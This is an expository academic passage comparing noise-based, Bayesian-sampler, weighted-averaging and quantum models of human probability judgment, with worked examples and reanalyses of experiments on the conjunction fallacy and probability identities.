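The first test used data that Costello had originally collected to find out whether people commit probability fallacies about repeatable events as well as unique ones. Eighty-three participants judged twelve pairs of weather events, each combining cloudy, windy, sunny or thundery with cold, frosty or sleety. About half gave the probability that a randomly selected day in Ireland would have that weather. The others imagined 100 random days and said how many would have it. Everyone answered on a scale from 0 to 100, and the questions appeared in random order.

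Each participant's four judgments of a pair give one value of P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), for a total of 996 values. Their mean was 0.66 points, with a standard deviation of 27.1. Individual sets of answers were often far from coherent, but the departures were symmetrical around a point very close to zero.

For the second experiment, Costello and Watts recruited 68 computer science undergraduates in Dublin and excluded two who had answered 0 or 100 to almost everything. The remaining 66 judged nine pairs, combining cold, rainy or icy with windy, cloudy or sunny. This time there were also questions such as "cold and not windy", which made it possible to test eight identities with 594 values each:

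| Identity | Model's average | Observed mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | −3.90 | 27.7 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(B) − P(A and not B) | 0 | 3.82 | 30.1 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | d | 25.37 | 31.5 |
| P(B) + P(A and not B) − P(A or B) | d | 22.51 | 28.3 |
| P(A and not B) + P(A and B) − P(A) | d | 26.50 | 28.0 |
| P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(B) | d | 26.23 | 29.1 |
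| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2d | 48.74 | 42.2 |
| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + 2P(A and B) − P(A) − P(B) | 2d | 52.72 | 50.0 |

The values fall into the three predicted groups, near 0, 25 and 50, even though the individual answers look disorderly.

The paper's phrase "no systematic bias" is stronger than the data in the table allow. Costello and Watts emphasise that the first two identities together average −0.01, but that figure pools means of −3.90 and 3.82, which nearly cancel. If the 594 values were independent, each mean would have a standard error of about 1.2 points and would lie more than three standard errors from zero. Values from the same person are not independent, so the real uncertainty may be larger. Both means are still small beside the 25 points that remain when one term is left over, so "close to zero" is a fair description.

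The eight rows also overlap, so they are not eight separate tests. Each identity in the last group is the sum of two from the middle group; for example, 48.74 is 22.51 + 26.23. The four identities in the middle group differ from one another only by the two at the top, so if those two average zero, the middle four must have the same average. The independent findings are that the top two expressions are near zero and that the others are well above it. The overlap also helps explain why six estimates of each participant's d, one from each of the last six rows, correlated at 0.79 on average.

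Later data are mostly consistent with this. In *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, Costello and Watts (2018) report that the first identity, calculated from judgments on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.00 and 0.03 in two groups who judged weather, and −0.07 for judgments of future political and economic events. Of the 16 pairs of events, 15 have averages within 0.08 of zero. The exception, at −0.19, pairs "Europe has grown noticeably poorer" with "unemployment in Europe is above 20%". However, all six pairs of future events have negative averages, which random scatter around zero would seldom produce. Zhu and colleagues note that single pairs deviate from zero in predictable ways, which later versions of PT+N explain by extra noise in judgments of "and" and "or".

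The size of d is another difficulty. Taken at face value, the second experiment implies that people misread about one memory in four. For the future events, the identities with one surplus term averaged 0.38 and 0.43, which would put d near 0.4, although some of the surplus may come from the extra noise just mentioned. If d were 0.4, average judgments could range only from 0.4 to 0.6, however likely or unlikely the event. *Variance and accuracy in probability estimation from samples* (2020), a University College Dublin thesis, notes that noise theories usually assume that people's reasoning varies enough to cause the biases.

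### Does the cancellation rule out heuristics?

Costello and Watts argue against heuristics on the grounds that the errors of separate heuristics would have no reason to cancel. Something would have to calibrate the four errors in the first identity against one another, which would require following the rule that P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). A set of heuristics that followed this rule would amount to probability theory. Costello and Watts do not base their case on the model's ability to explain known biases, since other theories explain them too.

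The cancellation also occurred in people who often broke other rules of probability. In the first experiment, the number of conjunction and disjunction fallacies participants committed was not significantly correlated with their average on the identity (r = −0.11). General competence at probability therefore does not seem to explain the result.

The argument works against heuristics with unrelated errors, but some heuristics have related ones. Nilsson, Juslin and colleagues proposed that people judge "A and B" by taking a weighted average of their judgments of A and B, with more weight on the lower, and judge "A or B" in the same way with more weight on the higher. Suppose the heavier weight is five sixths in both cases. Someone who puts cold at 30% and rain at 60% will then put "rain and cold" at 35% and "rain or cold" at 55%. The Dubliner at the start gave these same answers, which broke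 several rules of probability but satisfied this identity. The identity must hold even if the person never counts rainy or cold days, because the share of each judgment left out of the "and" answer goes into the "or" answer.

The same rule reproduces the rest of the table's pattern. If the person also puts "not cold" at 70% and "not rainy" at 40%, the second identity equals zero, each of the four in the middle group comes to about 37 points, and the last two come to about 73. In PT+N this leftover amount is d for every pair, but under this rule it depends on the events. With weights of five sixths and one sixth, it falls toward 17 points when one event of the pair is close to impossible or certain, and rises toward 50 when both are close to 50%. We cannot tell from averages over nine pairs which of these is right.

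Fisher and Wolfe (2014), in *Are People Naïve Probability Theorists?*, compared a version of the noise account with weighted averaging. Judgments followed the addition law apart from random variation, as both theories predict. Where the theories disagree, the results gave more support to the noise account. For example, people committed more conjunction and disjunction fallacies when the order of the questions made their judgments noisier. But judgments of "or" were no noisier than judgments of "and", contrary to the noise account's prediction. The cancellation is good evidence that people's judgments of related events are systematically linked, but weaker evidence that the link comes from a coherent store of memories.

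### What the model leaves out

Costello and Watts kept the model simple because a version with many adjustable parts could fit almost any data. They list several simplifications. A remembered day either is cloudy or is not, although most categories shade into their opposites. Noise enters only when the person reads a flag, although it probably also affects perception, storage and the final response. The 2014 model does not cover conditional probabilities, such as the chance of rain given that it is cold, or biases such as the neglect of base rates. In the later paper, they describe d as a single term for many sources of error, including the effects of context, and assume that none of these favours A over "not A".

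The model also takes the stored memories as given. P(A) is the proportion of stored episodes that contain A, and the model doesn't connect this proportion to the frequency of A in the world. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, expected people to overestimate dramatic, over-publicized causes of death such as homicide and to underestimate "quiet killers". If news reports fill a person's memory with homicides, that person will overestimate their frequency even without reading errors. Studies that compare judgments with true frequencies therefore mix errors in the contents of memory with errors in reading it. The identities avoid this problem because the proportions in an unrepresentative memory still obey the rules of probability.

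They avoid it only if people answer every question by sampling the same memories without bias. PT+N has no term for how a cue affects which memories come to mind, as when asking for words ending in "ing" brings up so many.

People can also judge events they have never experienced, such as Greece leaving the European Union. Costello and Watts argue that remembering and imagining are closely related, so a person can imagine several futures and count those in which the event occurs. This extends the model to almost any question, but it loses the feature that guaranteed coherence. Stored memories exist before any question is asked, and the cold and rainy days among them are a subset of the cold days. People imagine futures only in response to a question, and someone who imagines one set for "Greece leaves" and another for "Greece and Britain both leave" may draw the two sets from different distributions.

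## Combining a small sample with a prior

The Bayesian sampler explains why people's answers are too moderate without assuming that they misread the cases they sample. In this model, people treat a handful of cases as weak evidence and combine it with a prior, which pulls their answers toward the middle.

### One throw at a coconut

Suppose the visitor to the village fair can recall only one throw, which hit the coconut and knocked it off its stick. Going by raw frequencies, the visitor would assign a probability of 1 to a hit, 1 to a hit that knocks the coconut off, and 0 to a hit that leaves it standing. These answers are coherent, since 1 + 0 = 1, but one hit doesn't justify certainty about the next throw. Zhu and colleagues add that people who had always lost a lottery would think it impossible to win if they judged only by the share of wins they remember.

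Raw frequencies leave out whatever the visitor believed before recalling the throw. Bayesian statisticians express such beliefs as a prior, a distribution that shows how plausible each value of the unknown probability p is before they see any evidence. The Bayesian sampler applies one generic prior to every question, the Beta(β, β) distribution, whose height at p is proportional to p^(β−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). It is symmetric, so it favours neither the event nor its absence. With β = 1 every value of p is equally plausible, and with β below 1 the values near 0 and 1 are the most plausible.

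If S of the N cases in the sample are hits, the chance of that result for a given p is proportional to p^S × (1 − p)^(N−S). Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior, giving

p^(S+β−1) × (1 − p)^(N−S+β−1)

This is again a Beta distribution, now with parameters S + β and N − S + β. The mean of a Beta(a, b) distribution is a/(a + b), and the model assumes that people report the mean:

estimate = (S + β)/(N + 2β)

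The prior therefore has the same effect as adding β imaginary hits and β imaginary misses to the sample. Statisticians call these pseudo-counts. With β = 1, the visitor's three answers become 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3.

Zhu and colleagues chose the mean because it minimises the expected squared error if the prior is correct. A person with β = 1 who instead reported the most plausible value of p would give the raw frequency.

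### The same averages as PT+N

Over many samples, S averages N × P(A), so the estimate averages

[N/(N + 2β)] × P(A) + β/(N + 2β)

In PT+N the average judgment is (1 − 2d)P(A) + d. The two expressions are identical if

d = β/(N + 2β)

because 1 − 2d is then N/(N + 2β). Zhu and colleagues call this the bridge condition.

With N = 8 and β = 1, d is 1/10. If the underlying probability of thunder is 0.05, eight recalled days include 0.4 thundery days on average, and adding the pseudo-counts gives 1.4 out of 10, or 0.14. A person who misreads one memory in ten also averages 0.14. The two averages match for every other underlying probability too, so average answers to such questions can't show whether a person misreads memories or reads them correctly and makes a reasonable allowance for a small sample. They don't determine N and β separately either, since N = 4 with β = 0.5 gives the same averages.

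The Bayesian sampler therefore shares PT+N's explanations of conservatism and subadditivity, and its predictions for the eight identities in the Irish weather experiment. But neither model can produce the physicians' total of 164%. Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*, point out that both models require the average judgments of an event and its complement to sum to 1. They also object that PT+N pulls judgments of even plainly impossible events, such as a flying cat made of cheese outside the house, toward the middle of the scale, and this applies to the Bayesian sampler as well.

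In PT+N, a larger sample doesn't change the average judgment, but in the Bayesian sampler the bias β/(N + 2β) shrinks toward zero as the sample size N grows.

This makes the large biases in the Irish data awkward. A surplus of 25 points requires N = 2β, so a person with β = 1 would answer from two remembered days and could only say 25%, 50% or 75%. Zhu and colleagues expect more varied answers in practice, partly because people add noise when they turn the result into a number.

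### Accuracy against coherence

Raw frequencies are coherent on average because their expected values equal the underlying probabilities, but the Bayesian sampler's answers are incoherent even on average. In the coconut example, 2/3 + 1/3 exceeds 2/3 by 1/3, which is the value of d that the bridge condition gives for N = 1 and β = 1. Zhu and colleagues argue that people gain accuracy in exchange for the lost coherence.

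Here accuracy means closeness to the underlying probability. The average squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, which gives

raw frequency: p(1 − p)/N

Bayesian sampler: [N × p(1 − p) + β²(1 − 2p)²]/(N + 2β)²

The prior reduces the variance but adds a bias, and the bias is largest for extreme probabilities. The square roots of these errors, in percentage points, show the effect for N = 8 and β = 1:

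| Underlying probability | Typical error, raw frequency | Typical error, Bayesian sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.7 | 10.9 |
| 15% | 12.6 | 12.3 |
| 30% | 16.2 | 13.6 |
| 50% | 17.7 | 14.1 |

The prior reduces error when the true probability is between about 14% and 86% and increases it outside that range. Its overall effect therefore depends on which probabilities people have to judge. If all values are equally common, as a prior with β = 1 assumes, the typical error falls from 14.4 to 12.9 points. In simulations, Zhu and colleagues found clear gains for samples of one to four, provided the prior was close to the true distribution, and little difference for samples of ten.

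Suppose the underlying probabilities that people face follow a Beta(b, b) distribution. Averaging the two error formulas over this distribution shows that the prior improves accuracy only if b is greater than Nβ/(2(N + β)). This threshold is always below β/2, so the prior can be quite wrong and still help, as long as the underlying probabilities don't tend to be much closer to 0 or 1 than the prior implies.

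Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence about b. They combined counts of phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance" in a large collection of British texts with the numbers people attach to these phrases. The best-fitting distribution was Beta(0.27, 0.27), in which values near 0 and 1 are the most common. Under this distribution, a person with β = 1 would do better than someone who reported raw frequencies from a sample of one, but worse with samples of two or more.

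A prior with β = 0.27 would improve a person's accuracy at every sample size, but it is too weak to explain the incoherence in people's answers. Even if the person remembered only one case, d would be 0.27/1.54, or about 0.18. The identity that uses only "and" and "or" questions and leaves 2d could then reach 35 points, whereas Costello and Watts observed 49. A prior with β = 0.5 could both improve accuracy and produce a surplus that large, but only if people answered from one case. This does not refute the accuracy argument, because the phrases people write are only a rough guide to the probabilities they need to judge. But it does mean that the prior's fit to people's answers is not evidence that the prior suits their environment.

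A symmetric prior is especially poor for events that are known to be rare. Someone with β = 1 who remembers a hundred lottery tickets, all losers, would estimate the chance of winning at 1/102, or about 1%. If the real chance is one in ten million, the naive estimate of zero is far closer.

People also may not have to give up coherence to be cautious. Zhu and colleagues argue that the sacrifice is small, because people who draw a new sample for each question will seldom give a coherent set of answers anyway. But they also describe a prior that would keep the averages coherent. It adds pseudo-counts to the four combinations of two events (both, only the first, only the second, neither), and every other answer follows from these. With half a pseudo-count for each combination, the visitor's single throw gives 1/2 for a hit that knocks the coconut off and 1/6 for one that doesn't, which sum to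 the 2/3 it gives for a hit.

By contrast, the generic prior is inconsistent across questions. With β = 1, it implies an average of 1/2 for "hit and knocked off" and 1/2 for "hit and not knocked off". The average for "hit" should be their sum, 1, but the prior makes it 1/2 as well. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people use this prior because everyday events have no fixed level of detail. Knocking the coconut off, for example, might or might not include leaving it intact, and a person with the coherent prior would have to decide this before choosing a formula. On this explanation, people accept incoherence as much to keep the rule simple as to be accurate.

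Their later study of poker players found that more coherent people were also more accurate. This is consistent with a trade-off in how people use a sample of a given size, because a larger sample improves both coherence and accuracy. With β = 1, estimates for three exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility sum to 133% on average if each is based on one case, and to 108% if each is based on ten. Zhu and colleagues simulated groups in which some people drew one case and others drew ten, assuming that 30% of novices and amateurs drew ten, and 90% of experts. The simulation reproduced the experts' advantage and the link between coherence and accuracy within each group.

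They chose these percentages to match the data and claim only that differences in sample size are enough to produce the link. Poker knowledge seems a less likely cause, because the link was present among novices and people did no better with cards than with an equivalent urn of coloured balls. The remaining candidates are general ability and motivation, which might produce the link through larger samples or in some other way. For the earlier study of economists, which found no clear link, the model predicts a correlation of only 0.09 and a 21% chance of a statistically significant result.

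The poker paper also cites a theorem that for any incoherent set of estimates, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the truth is. For the visitor's estimates of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, one such set is 7/9, 5/9 and 2/9. Its total squared error is smaller for every coherent set of true probabilities. People could therefore improve on the Bayesian sampler if they compared their answers and adjusted them together. The generic prior makes most sense for someone who answers each question separately.

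### Judging one event given another

The two models differ even in their average predictions for conditional probabilities, such as the chance of ice given frost. Suppose that 10% of days are icy, 10% are frosty and 8% are both, so the underlying probability of ice given frost is 0.8.

In PT+N, the person reads both flags on every remembered day and divides the number of days read as both icy and frosty by the number read as frosty. With d = 0.1, the 8% of days that are both have an 81% chance of being read as both. The 4% that are only one of the two have a 9% chance, and the 88% that are neither have a 1% chance. Overall, the person reads 7.7% of days as both and 18% as frosty. The judgment therefore averages about 0.43, which is so low because half of the days read as frosty were not frosty.

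In the Bayesian sampler, the person thinks only of frosty days and counts how many are icy. Zhu and colleagues consider this more plausible than simulating all kinds of days and discarding most of them, which would be wasteful. The usual formula then applies directly to the conditional probability. If that probability is 0.8, with N = 8 and β = 1, the average judgment is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.74.

The difference shows up in identities such as

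P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) − P(A)

which equals zero for coherent judgments, because every icy day either is frosty or is not. In PT+N the average judgments satisfy it exactly. The denominators cancel, and in the example the two products come to 0.077 and 0.103, which sum to the average judgment of 0.18 for ice. In the Bayesian sampler the products come to 0.133 and 0.097, which leaves a surplus of 5 points. The general expression for the surplus is

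d(1 − 2d) × [P(A given B) + P(A given not B) − 2P(A)]

This is zero if the events are independent. It is positive for two rare events that tend to occur together, and negative for two common ones. Three similar identities behave the same way. One swaps the roles of A and B, and the other two replace P(A given B) × P(B) with P(B given A) × P(A) or the reverse, which should make no difference.

Costello and Watts had already found all four close to zero for many pairs of events, as PT+N predicts. But the Bayesian sampler makes similar predictions for the pairs they chose.

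### Two experiments with English weather

Zhu and colleagues chose "icy" and "frosty" as a pair of rare events that go together, and "normal" and "typical" as a pair of common ones. Fifty-nine participants at the University of Warwick judged the probability of such weather on a random day in England. Each participant answered 20 questions about each pair, including some about conditional probabilities, and answered all 40 three times.

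For icy and frosty, all four identities were significantly above zero. For normal and typical, three were significantly below zero and the fourth did not clearly differ from zero. The Bayesian sampler predicted the direction of all seven deviations, and PT+N predicted none of them.

The researchers then fitted the models to each person's average answers. For each pair of events, a model had three adjustable underlying probabilities, such as the share of days that are both icy and frosty. These determined the underlying answers to all 20 questions. Because every model had a coherent source, the comparison could rank the readouts but not test whether the source was coherent. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the Bayesian sampler fitted best for 40 of the 59 people, PT+N for 18 and raw frequencies for one.

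People may have read some of the "or" questions in an unintended way. In "Gaussian or bell-shaped", for instance, the second term only explains the first, and "normal or typical" can be read the same way. When the researchers left out all the "or" questions, the Bayesian sampler was still the best fit for 63% of people, against 34% for PT+N. The four identities aren't affected, because they contain no "or" questions.

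A second experiment, which the researchers ran first, used less closely related events. Eighty-four people judged cold and rainy, windy and cloudy, and warm and snowy weather. For the first two pairs, both models predict values at or near zero for the four identities, and seven of the eight averages did not differ significantly from zero. The evidence that the eighth differed was ambiguous. The Bayesian sampler best fitted the average answers of 52 people, and PT+N best fitted those of the other 32. Zhu and colleagues did not analyse warm and snowy because they wanted this experiment to cover only mildly related events. Since warm days are rarely snowy, that pair could have been another test of the predictions about conditional probabilities.

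### The assumed size of the sample

When the researchers fitted individual answers instead of averages, the winner depended on how many cases they allowed a person to draw. They measured how far each model's predicted spread of answers would have to shift to match the actual one:

| Largest sample allowed | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Bayesian sampler fits more people | Bayesian sampler fits more people |
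| 24 or more | No clear winner at the largest sizes | PT+N fits more people |

Large samples give PT+N an advantage because they let it produce answers that are both steady and biased. In the Bayesian sampler, a sample large enough to make the answers steady also removes nearly all the bias. With N = 250 and β = 1, d is only 0.004. But people can also give steady, biased answers by rounding. Someone whose estimates range from 65 to 70 but who always types 70 will look very consistent. PT+N's advantage with large samples may therefore come from how people report numbers rather than from how they read their memories. This measure also did not correct for differences in the models' complexity.

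Extreme answers are a more direct problem for the Bayesian sampler. With any β above zero, its estimates are never exactly 0 or 100%, and with N = 8 and β = 1 they are never below 10%. PT+N allows answers of exactly 0 or 100%. With eight memories and d = 0.1, a person would give thunder a probability of zero about 30% of the time. In the first experiment, 19 of the 59 participants answered 0 or 100 at least once, as did 11 of the 84 in the second.

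Zhu and colleagues suggest that some of these people reasoned without samples, for example by treating "icy" and "frosty" as the same thing, which makes "icy and not frosty" impossible. When Zhu and colleagues excluded the 19, six of the eight identities still deviated from zero in the predicted direction. The Bayesian sampler was the best-fitting model for 60% of the remaining 40 people, which is no longer significantly more than half.

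The identities in the first experiment are the strongest evidence against the original PT+N, but, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, they test how people judge conditional probabilities, not whether people use a prior. If PT+N were changed so that people also thought only of frosty days and then misread some of them, the two models would make the same average predictions for every question in the experiments.

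Powell (2023), in *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments*, reanalysed the same data with methods that allow for rounding to the nearest 5 or 10 and for occasional stray answers. The model that best explained the data combined noise in reading samples with direct judgment of conditional probabilities. On this analysis, the 2020 data support the Bayesian sampler's account of conditional probabilities but not its prior.

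## Whether noise can explain the conjunction fallacy

In a coherent source, "A and B" is never more probable than A. PT+N and the Bayesian sampler both assume such a source, so they have to explain why people often judge "A and B" to be more probable. Random errors of equal size can produce this reversal in single answers but not on average, so it matters whether people's average estimates are reversed too.

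### How scatter reverses two answers

Suppose a person remembers 100 days, of which 30 were cold and 20 were both rainy and cold. In PT+N, the person counts the days again for each question. With a read-error rate of d = 0.25, the judgments average 0.40 for "cold" and 0.35 for "rainy and cold", so "cold" is correctly rated more likely on average. But both judgments vary from count to count, and sometimes the one for "rainy and cold" comes out higher, which is the conjunction fallacy.

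Costello and Watts write each judgment as its average plus a random deviation e. The person commits the fallacy when

(1 − 2d)P(A) + d + e(A) < (1 − 2d)P(A and B) + d + e(A and B)

The two d's cancel, and rearranging gives

[P(A) − P(A and B)](1 − 2d) < e(A and B) − e(A)

The left side is the distance between the two averages, 0.05 in the example. The right side is the difference between the two random errors, which is as likely to be positive as negative. It exceeds 0.05 in about 18% of pairs of answers. The rate depends on the amount of noise and on how close the two underlying probabilities are:

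| "Cold" | "Rainy and cold" | Read-error rate | Chance of the fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 0.10 | 2% |
| 30% | 20% | 0.25 | 18% |
| 30% | 29% | 0.25 | 44% |

So the fallacy should be most common when nearly every A is also a B. An experiment by Tversky and Kahneman fits this prediction. They asked one group whether it was more probable that a Mr. F. had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. In this group, 58% chose the second. For another group, the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr. G., and 29% chose the second. The separate events are equally probable in both versions. But heart attacks are more common among older men, so the probability of "heart attack and over 55" is closer to that of "heart attack" when both events concern the same man.

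### The 50% ceiling

Even 58% is too high for this simple model. The left side of the condition is never below zero, and it equals zero when every A is also a B. In that case "A and B" comes out above A in at most half of all pairs of answers, and no other choice of events or noise rate gives a higher figure.

The ceiling applies when "A and B" is compared with one particular part. If a researcher counts a fallacy whenever "A and B" is rated above at least one part, and all three events are equally probable, the rate can reach two thirds, because the conjunction is the lowest of three equally noisy judgments only a third of the time. This doesn't explain the Linda results, because people think she is much more likely to be a feminist than a bank teller.

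In 2014, Costello and Watts argued that the fallacy rates above 80% in the Linda problem are artificially high. For example, some people may take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", and then their ranking is not a fallacy. When researchers asked people to bet, or offered "A and not B" as a third option, the rates were typically between 10% and 50%. When they asked how many women out of a group fit each description, the rates were typically between 20% and 40%.

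Fallacy rates exceed the 50% ceiling even in Costello and Watts's own weather questions, which have no character sketch. Costello and colleagues list the rates for the twelve pairs of events in the first Irish experiment. Eight are above 50%, and the highest is 66%, for "cloudy and sleety". More importantly, for the same eight pairs, the average estimate for the conjunction is higher than the average for one of its parts. People gave "sleety" an average of 0.24 and "cloudy and sleety" an average of 0.37. Averaging over 83 people removes most of the scatter, so what remains is persistent incoherence that the simple model cannot produce.

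### Extra noise for "and"

Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, therefore dropped the assumption that people misread all kinds of events equally often. Deciding whether a day was both rainy and cold takes two decisions, and either can go wrong. They raised the read-error rate for conjunctions from d to d + Δd, and did the same for "or". The average judgment of a conjunction becomes

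[1 − 2(d + Δd)] × P(A and B) + d + Δd

which is higher than the average judgment of A whenever

Δd × [1 − 2P(A and B)] > (1 − 2d) × [P(A) − P(A and B)]

Suppose that 5% of women who fit Linda's description are bank tellers and 4% are feminist bank tellers, with d = 0.1 and Δd = 0.05. The average judgment is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.14 for "bank teller" and 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.178 for "feminist bank teller". The second is higher because errors inflate the counts of rare events, and the conjunction has the higher error rate. A person who goes through 100 remembered or imagined women will commit the fallacy about 76% of the time. With 1,000 women, this rises above 99%, because a larger sample reduces random variation but not the bias.

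The Bayesian sampler can produce the same reversal if people draw a smaller sample, N′, for conjunctions, because the prior then counts for more. Someone with β = 1 who draws eight women for "bank teller" and four for "feminist bank teller", and finds no match in either sample, will answer 1/10 and 1/6 respectively. With the underlying probabilities above, this person commits the fallacy about 71% of the time. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) also applies the Bayesian sampler to chatbots' answers.

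### How much extra noise the answers require

The repair is testable because the formulas imply that the average judgment of "A and B" can exceed that of A by at most Δd and can never be lower than d + Δd.

Fisk and Pidgeon collected suitable data in 1996, and Costello and Watts reprint them. People judged 29 conjunctions from ten scenarios, including Linda's. The conjunction with the highest fallacy rate (84%) had an average judgment of 0.42, while its less likely part averaged 0.21, so Δd must be at least 0.21. The conjunction with the lowest rate (7%) averaged 0.08, so d + Δd can be at most 0.08. No single Δd meets both requirements, and no single N′ does either, because the Bayesian sampler's averages have the same form.

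Costello and Watts nevertheless report a close fit to these data. With d = 0.05 and Δd = 0.015, their simulated fallacy rates differed from the observed ones by only 3.9 percentage points on average. They got this fit by choosing an underlying probability for each of the 29 conjunctions to match its fallacy rate. They defend this choice by saying that probability theory confines each value to a narrow range, and they claim only that the model can match the rates, not that it predicted them.

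The simulation does much worse at matching the size of people's judgments. In ten of the conjunctions, one part was likely and the other unlikely. People's average judgments of these conjunctions were about 10 points above those of the unlikely part, but the simulated averages were less than one point above. Each simulated person had 250 memories and made few errors, so even a tiny difference between averages produced frequent fallacies, though the highest simulated fallacy rate was only 69%.

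Noise could also vary from one conjunction to another. Costello and Watts expect more noise for complicated events and for questions that come with a story. This variation might rescue the model, but only if researchers can measure the noise separately from the fallacies it is supposed to explain.

There is some evidence of this kind. Zhao, Shah and Osherson showed people sets of coloured shapes and asked how likely a random item was to be red, or to be a red square. Costello and Watts found that estimates for conjunctions varied more between people and were less accurate, with a typical error of 0.08, compared with 0.03 for single properties. They estimated Δd at 0.04. But the errors don't fit the pattern that misreading would produce. When the true figure for a conjunction was 40%, the average estimates in the two experiments were 50% and 51%, and when it was 80%, they were 80% and 78%.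 Misreading would move 40% toward 50% but never past it, and would lower 80% to about 75%.

In the Irish weather data, answers given as frequencies also varied more for conjunctions than for single events, with average standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.16. Answers given as probabilities varied by almost the same amount for both. These figures measure variation between people, who may remember different weather.

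Better evidence comes from P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). Extra noise should shift the average of this expression from zero to 2Δd × [P(A) + P(B) − 1], which is positive for two common events and negative for two rare ones. Costello and Watts found the predicted relationship across 24 averages (r = 0.58). But the slope implies a Δd of at most about 0.05, while the judgments of "cloudy and sleety" in the same experiment require at least 0.13. People may well make more errors with conjunctions, but apparently not enough to explain the largest reversals.

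### Averaging the parts

The weighted-averaging account can explain large reversals, since an average of two different judgments is always higher than the lower one. In 2016, Nilsson, Juslin and Winman used this account to challenge Costello and Watts's main evidence, because weighted averaging satisfies the same identity.

Costello and Watts accept this, but reply that averaging predicts too many fallacies. If people averaged the probabilities of the two parts without noise, they would commit the fallacy every time, unless the parts were equally likely. Random errors would sometimes push the estimate for the conjunction below the estimate for its less likely part, but no more than half the time. Averaging therefore predicts a fallacy rate of at least 50%, while the simple noise model predicts at most 50%. Fisk and Pidgeon found average rates of 61% for a likely event paired with an unlikely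 one, 37% for two likely events and 30% for two unlikely ones.

The average judgments are an even clearer problem for averaging. In seven of the nine conjunctions of two unlikely events, people's average judgment of the conjunction was lower than their average judgment of either part, which is impossible for a weighted average. The heart-attack experiment is also hard for averaging to explain, because the parts were the same in both versions and averaging would give the same answer for each. So averaging explains the large excess when a likely event joins an unlikely one, and PT+N explains the low judgments for two unlikely events, but neither explains both.

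The two accounts also make different predictions about who commits the fallacy most. Random errors cause fallacies in PT+N but prevent some of them under averaging. Costello and Watts found that people with higher estimated values of d committed more fallacies. This supports PT+N less than it seems to, because they estimated d from sums in which the judgment of "A and B" mostly has a plus sign. Anyone who overrates conjunctions, for whatever reason, will therefore tend to have a high estimated d and commit many fallacies.

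### Judging support instead of probability

In *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, Crupi and Tentori (2016) agreed with several of Costello and Watts's points but argued that recent experiments contradict the noise explanation of the conjunction fallacy. They also pointed out that judgments distorted by noise are still systematically biased, so it is unclear in what sense they are "surprisingly rational".

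The experiments concern evidential support, which researchers also call inductive confirmation. Evidence supports a claim if it makes the claim more probable, but a well-supported claim can still be improbable. In a hypothetical example, 1% of all women are bank tellers and 0.2% are feminist bank tellers, while among women who fit Linda's description the figures are 0.5% and 0.4%. The description halves the probability of "bank teller" and doubles that of "feminist bank teller", so someone who answers according to support will choose "feminist bank teller" even though it is still less probable.

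Tentori, Crupi and Russo reported in 2013 that the fallacy depends mainly on how strongly the description, or the other part of the conjunction, supports the added event. In PT+N, support matters only through its effect on the underlying probabilities, so two conjunctions with equal underlying probabilities should produce the fallacy equally often when people compare them with the same part, however strongly the evidence supports the added event.

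Costello and Watts replied that other experiments contradict the support account, and that PT+N can reproduce the 2013 results for some values of d and Δd. Two years later, Costello and colleagues conceded that the second argument is "to some extent unconvincing" without a reason to expect those values, so the objection remains partly unanswered.

The support account has an advantage over Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, in which people judge how closely Linda resembles a typical feminist bank teller. In 1991, Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen found that the fallacy was just as common for mixed conjunctions such as "Linda is a feminist and Bill plays jazz", where no single person can resemble the combined category. Linda's description still supports the first half of that statement. But they also found the fallacy in questions about aliens on imaginary planets, of whom people had no typical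 image.

### Quantum probability

Other researchers have replaced the standard rules of probability. In *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors*, Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues (2011) used the mathematics of quantum theory to describe judgments. Their approach does not require quantum physics in the brain.

In a simple version, a person's state of mind is an arrow of length one, and each event is a direction. The probability of an event is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that direction, which equals the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and the direction. Considering an event turns the arrow to point in that event's direction, which changes the probability of the next event the person considers.

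Suppose the arrow for Linda lies 30 degrees from "feminist" and 80 degrees from "bank teller", and the two directions are 50 degrees apart. A person who judges "bank teller" directly gives it a probability of cos²(80°) = 0.03. To judge the conjunction, the person first considers "feminist", with a probability of cos²(30°) = 0.75, and then considers "bank teller" from the "feminist" direction, with a probability of cos²(50°) = 0.41. The product is 0.31, about ten times the probability of "bank teller" alone.

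Such reversals are possible only for incompatible events, which a person cannot assess together, so the order of assessment matters. For compatible events, the quantum rules reduce to those of ordinary probability. In the model, a conjunction also cannot be judged more probable than the event considered first, because its probability is that event's probability times a number no greater than one. Busemeyer and colleagues assume that people consider a cause before its effect and, if neither event causes the other, the likelier event first.

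### Four tests of the quantum model

Costello and colleagues used these restrictions to test the quantum model against PT+N in four experiments. The first two reanalysed the Irish weather data. Weather events should be compatible, because people in Ireland have experienced most of the combinations and judge them all from the same knowledge. Yet fallacy rates ranged from 37% to 66%.

Costello and colleagues also checked compatibility by comparing people who thought A likelier with people who thought B likelier, since the two groups should consider the events in different orders. The groups' judgments of the conjunction differed reliably for only one pair, "sunny and sleety", which had the lowest fallacy rate. The researchers acknowledge that this check is indirect. They also found that the fallacy rate correlated strongly with the difference between the average judgments of the conjunction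 and its less likely part (r = 0.93). This is only weak evidence for PT+N in particular, because both measures come from the same answers and would be correlated under most theories.

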